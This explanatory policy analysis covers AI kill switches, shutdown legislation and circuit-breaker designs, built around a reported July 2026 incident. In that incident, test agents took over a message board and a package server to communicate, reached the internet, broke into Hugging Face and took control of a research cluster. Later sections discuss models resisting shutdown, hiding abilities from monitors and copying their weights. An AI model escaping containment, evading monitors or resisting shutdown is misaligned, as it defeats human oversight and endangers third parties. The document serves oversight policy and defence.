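Nobody knows whether an automatic stop on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. The closest evidence is the partial shutdown of 5 July. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A stop in June might therefore have delayed the break-in by only a few days if OpenAI had made similar repairs and restarted just as quickly.

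A lockout like a boiler's would have helped only if OpenAI had dealt with the whole cause before restarting. Part of the cause was probably the tasks themselves. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI restarted the test with those tasks still in it, so the agents had the same reason to look for another way out.

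A stop in late May might have achieved more. According to Willison's timeline, based on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to the package server and the messages earlier agents had left there. This appears to be the model that later led the break-in. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the probing and unauthorised communication. If the company had closed the message board before 11 June, the model might have had less opportunity to learn this behaviour, although agents had also found other ways to communicate during training.

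Outsiders can't yet judge the decision of 27 June. Wijk and colleagues focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff respond to this kind of incident.

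## How could an AI system be stopped, and what would set off the stop?

People could stop an AI system at several points, from the program that runs a single agent to the power supply of a data centre. In July 2026 OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but no rule required anyone to do so. Most laws proposed since then would give more people the power to order a stop but still leave them to decide when.

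### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a kill switch can exist at many levels, from hardware to software, and that each level has an "intervention owner" with technical control over it. The owner isn't always the company that developed the model. A stop can be narrow or broad at any level. For example, a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table applies this scheme to six levels and gives timings from cases described earlier.

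| Level | Who holds the switch | What keeps running | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | whoever runs the program around the model | other agents, and anything this one has started elsewhere | 5.5 hours from alert to first stops at OpenAI |
| Account | the company that sells access | other accounts, including any the same person holds | minutes for Google Cloud's automatic spend caps |
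| Model service | the developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | other versions, and copies on other companies' computers | 10 days for every version of OpenAI's research model |
| Network | a network operator, or the target of the attack | the agent itself, which can look for another route | 2 days from detection at Hugging Face |
| Chip | the owner of the machine | copies on other chips | unknown |
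| Data centre | its operator or electricity supplier | copies in other data centres | unknown |

Most of these times depend mainly on how quickly people act. A computer can end a program almost at once, but someone first has to notice a problem, decide to act and find every copy. Cutting the power to a chip is also quick once the right operator has agreed to do it.

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access could deal with a criminal who uses a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may have to use broader switches together.

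An emergency plan should therefore settle some questions in advance. Feldgoise and colleagues list several: where is the incident coming from, what is the least disruptive way to halt it, who owns that switch and how can they be reached, and how can someone check that the stop worked?

The first of these questions took days to answer in July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, an official who wanted to order a stop would not have known which company to call.

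Suppose identifying the source takes four days, and choosing a switch and reaching its owner takes another two hours. Cutting those two hours to ten minutes would shorten the response by only 2%. Knowing whose agent it is would save far more time. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced in September, is aimed partly at this problem. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would ask the US standards institute to develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidelines on tracking them and verifying who built them.

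### Stops that need no decision

An automatic stop doesn't have to wait for a decision. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tiered circuit breakers for groups of agents, which could catch a danger that isn't visible in any single agent.

The agents in OpenAI's sandbox together posted to the message board about once every six seconds, but each agent posted only about once every two hours. A trigger that allowed each agent one message a minute would never have fired, whereas one that counted the group's messages could have fired within minutes.

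A tiered system could respond more strongly as the evidence grows. The first tier might close the shared channel, the next might pause the whole group, and the last might withdraw the model. The thresholds would have to suit the group, since ten messages a minute is normal for agents meant to work as a team.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* considers a more unusual design, in which the system aims to shut itself down once it gains a worrying ability. Such a system would not have the reason to resist shutdown that people usually worry about, which is that a capable system can't achieve its aims while it is off.

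Suppose developers put the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously skilled hacker could get through. A weaker system can't reach the switch, so it keeps working. If a later version becomes skilled enough, it gets through and turns itself off, possibly before anyone has noticed the new skill. The shutdown would be very fast, and nobody would need to forecast when the skill would appear.

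The weakness is that developers would have to train this aim into the system reliably, and if they could be sure of a system's aims, they would have less need of a kill switch. A system that only seemed to have the aim might get through the barrier and do something else. A system stuck behind the barrier might also find it easier to alarm people into switching it off than to get through.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

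The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The bill contains no automatic trigger. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes, the company would carry out a shutdown order, so the government would have no switch of its own.

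Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Its sponsor, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

| Part of the bill | What it provides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The department defines who is covered and requires a shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
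| Incident reports | The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after it becomes aware |
| Emergency order | The secretary may order proportionate action once a covered incident "has occurred" | none |
| After an order | The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | "as soon as practicable" |
| Reconsideration | The company may ask the secretary to think again, but the order stays in force | 48 hours to ask, 5 days to answer |
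| Court review | The company may go to a federal appeals court | 60 days to file |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions | after notice and a chance of a hearing |

To have a shutdown capability, a company must be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

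The duties apply only if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Bhargava, whom TechTarget interviewed about the bill, expects few companies to reach that revenue.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
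- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary could act on an early sign, provided that someone reported it, because only the second kind of incident involves any damage. Once a system hides one action from its monitor, it meets the third condition and an incident "has occurred", perhaps long before the system harms anyone.

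However, such broad conditions could produce many reports. Anthropic's monitors have blocked at least 21,000 decisions by the company's internal agents. If 1% of those met the bill's definition, Anthropic would have to send the department about 210 reports, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered.

The bill also lists milder measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. But the secretary only has to consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps, and the emergency power does not extend to a credible risk. The nearest equivalent is a clause requiring companies to be able to suspend an account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk, but it does not clearly oblige them to suspend it.

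Supporters have described a wider power than the bill contains. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, one supporter says the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The release also says the bill addresses the problem that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. But under the bill, a dangerous ability is a covered incident only if the model hides it or uses it in one of the ways listed, so the secretary could not have ordered that shutdown based on the ability alone.

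### A harm that takes minutes

An emergency order would probably come too late to stop a fast-moving harm. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. An AI system causing losses at that average rate would reach the bill's $100 million threshold in about ten minutes.

That would leave 35 minutes before the losses matched Knight's. In that time someone would have to alert the department, and the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before making a finding. The company would then have to receive the order and carry it out. Its incident report would not be due for almost 15 days.

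Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a similar objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The fines wouldn't speed things up much either. They accrue by the day, so a company that ignored an emergency order for six hours on a single day would risk at most $20 million.

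The bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability is more useful for harms this fast, because a company can use its own switch without waiting for an order. But the bill doesn't say how quickly the switch has to work or require regular drills. The department could add a time limit and drills when it writes the rules. At Knight's average rate of loss, a switch that worked within one minute of detection would limit further losses to about $10 million.

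The emergency power is better suited to dangers that develop over days or weeks, and to companies that refuse to act. OpenAI's warnings in 2026 began more than six weeks before the break-in, so the government would have had ample time to issue an order if it had known about them.

### Would it have covered the July 2026 incident?

The bill probably would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, although the press release presents it as an answer to that incident. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters presumably did not have the break-in in mind. The date also weakens Reason's complaint that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to it.

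The main obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The July agents were taking a hacking test, so the bill might not cover the incident, as Broadband Breakfast notes.

The exclusion arguably didn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied.

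OpenAI had also not released the research model that did most of the hacking. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover a model used only inside the company, however dangerous the model was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, might be exempt for a different reason. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, and a model that first went on sale in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. The department could avoid this by treating a family of models as one technology, since the bill lets it update the definitions.

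Even if the bill had applied, the reporting deadline would have mattered. The next table compares the bill's 15-day deadline with the 48-hour deadline that California's advisers have since recommended for their state, on the assumption that each early warning counted as a covered incident.

| Warning at OpenAI | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 48 hours | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
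| 26 May: agents exchange messages and reach the internet | 10 June | 28 May | 11 July |
| 27 June: responders find agents using the package server to communicate | 12 July | 29 June | 11 July |

Under the 15-day rule, the report on the June warning would have been due the day after the break-in.

The testing exclusion exists because evaluators provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and without it an ordinary safety test could become a reportable incident. A narrower version could exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It would have stopped covering the July agents when they reached the internet on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

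### Other bills, and the European rule

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by the Republican senator John Kennedy, would let companies decide when to stop their AI systems. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and that a single objection from Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the request. The bill would guarantee that a switch existed, but it would have changed little in July because OpenAI could already stop its agents.

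The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident occurred, and the power would cover products as well as development. The bill was one of several proposals before Congress this autumn, and none has become law. As introduced, it would also have limited what states could require of AI developers, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

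Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The article sets no threshold for pressing the button, so the overseer has to decide when to press it. The law is in force, but the EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

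TechTarget reports that some companies, without waiting for legislation, have begun to put provisions resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI suppliers. Such a provision lets a customer decide for itself when to stop using a model, but it would not affect other customers' use of the same model.

### California's plan

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). SB 53, which he signed in 2025, relies on disclosure instead. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Jefferson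 Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar for a reportable incident as high.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but did not itself create a switch or a trigger. La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* (2026) reports that the order raised the possibility of an independent organisation continually verifying that each developer's switch works. The federal bill is weaker on this point because it provides for an audit only after an emergency order.

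The recommendations that followed go much further. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

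This trigger can act before any incident, which is an advantage over the federal bill, but it depends on a forecast. Compelling evidence of a threat may appear only when little time is left, and a system that hid its aims well might produce no such evidence until it acted.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's shutdown power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. If the state had to ask first and wait for a refusal, that would delay the shutdown further.

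The recommendations are not yet law. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom plans another executive order so that agencies can prepare for laws that haven't passed.

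Legislatures also take time to respond. Wiblin, who supports the plan described in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues there that the most important rules have to be in place within nine months at most, because AI systems may soon do nearly all the work of developing their successors. By that estimate, a bill that spent most of 2027 in committee would be too late.

| Measure | What sets off the stop | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
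|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | a covered incident has occurred | secretary of homeland security | in a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the company's judgment | the company | blocked from fast-track passage |
| FRONTIER Act | imminent catastrophic risk | commerce secretary | introduced, not law |
| California's September order | nothing, since it only commissioned advice | nobody | carried out |
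| California's November recommendations | compelling evidence of an imminent threat or serious risk of lost control | state officials, subject to the courts | awaiting a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | the overseer's judgment | the overseer | law, but this duty is postponed |

### Copies that an order can't reach

A company can switch off only the copies it controls. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and an order to the developer won't stop them. The same is true if someone steals the weights or an agent copies them to another computer.

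A few surviving copies could undo much of a shutdown. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue system are running and the survivors can double in number every day. A stop that reaches 99% of them leaves ten, which grow back to 1,000 in 6.6 days. A stop that reaches 99.9% leaves one, and the recovery takes ten days, only about three days longer.

The calculation assumes that the copies can find enough chips and that nobody hunts them down. But large models need expensive hardware, which limits where they can run. Cloud companies could cut off the chips that unauthorised copies are using, but they would need to be able to recognise such copies and have an arrangement with the developer or the government before the emergency.

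An earlier trigger would help more. The Kill Switch Act counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. A company that stopped the model automatically at that point might do so before any copy had left its servers.

### Services that depend on the model

Switching off a widely used model could itself do serious harm. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The breadth of a stop matters so much because the harm it avoids has to be weighed against the harm a needless stop would do.

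If an alert has a 10% chance of being genuine, a stop is worthwhile when the harm it would avoid is more than nine times the cost of a needless stop. If needlessly suspending one account costs $1,000, the harm has to exceed $9,000. If needlessly shutting down the whole service costs customers $20 million, the harm has to exceed $180 million. A company that can only shut down everything therefore has good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

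The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider this problem when it writes the rules, including the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A backup would make people less reluctant to use the switch, but an earlier version may share the fault. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models, so a backup from that family would not have helped.

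### Misuse of the switch

Thierer argues that the government is far more likely to misuse the shutdown power than to use it to stop an emergency. The bill defines an unintended goal so broadly that an official could, for instance, call an embarrassing answer a loss of control and order the model offline.

The bill includes some protection, since an order has to be proportionate and the secretary has to report it to Congress. But a company's request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and the request fails if the secretary hasn't answered within five days. A company with a good case could therefore be offline for most of a week unless a court intervened sooner. California's version would also take effect immediately, but developers could ask a court for a temporary injunction.

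Requiring an independent technical finding before a long shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but requiring one before a short shutdown would slow the response. One option is to let officials order a brief pause on limited evidence and make the order expire unless a court or an independent body renews it. Officials could then act quickly, and a mistaken or dishonest order would do less damage.

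Thierer also worries that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety. This objection is stronger against a rule that only requires a switch to exist than against one that sets a response time and requires testing.

DW raises nearly the opposite concern, that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. Officials could inspect a company after it confirmed a shutdown, but could not carry out the shutdown themselves.

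### Would a model resist?

A switch may not work if the AI system can interfere with it. In the press release from Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Wiblin reports that California's plan would require switches that a company's own AI systems can't compromise.

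The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the difficulty of shutting down an AI system is overstated. The July incident partly supports this view. The agents were skilled enough to break into two companies, but stopping them took a long time because people did not act on warnings or had not found every version of the model. Better procedures would have shortened those delays, even without progress on preventing AI systems from resisting shutdown.

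The incident is weaker evidence about a system that is trying to stay on. The July agents were trying to pass a test, not to avoid shutdown. They gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before the stops began. An agent with that kind of access might be able to block a stop command or restart itself afterwards.

The Kill Switch Act treats sabotage of a shutdown instruction as grounds for an emergency order. By then, the company's usual switch has failed, so an order to use it again may achieve nothing. The company would need a second switch that does not depend on the same software, such as a way to cut the power to the machines. Cutting the power would also halt everything else running on them, and it would work only if the company knew which machines to turn off.
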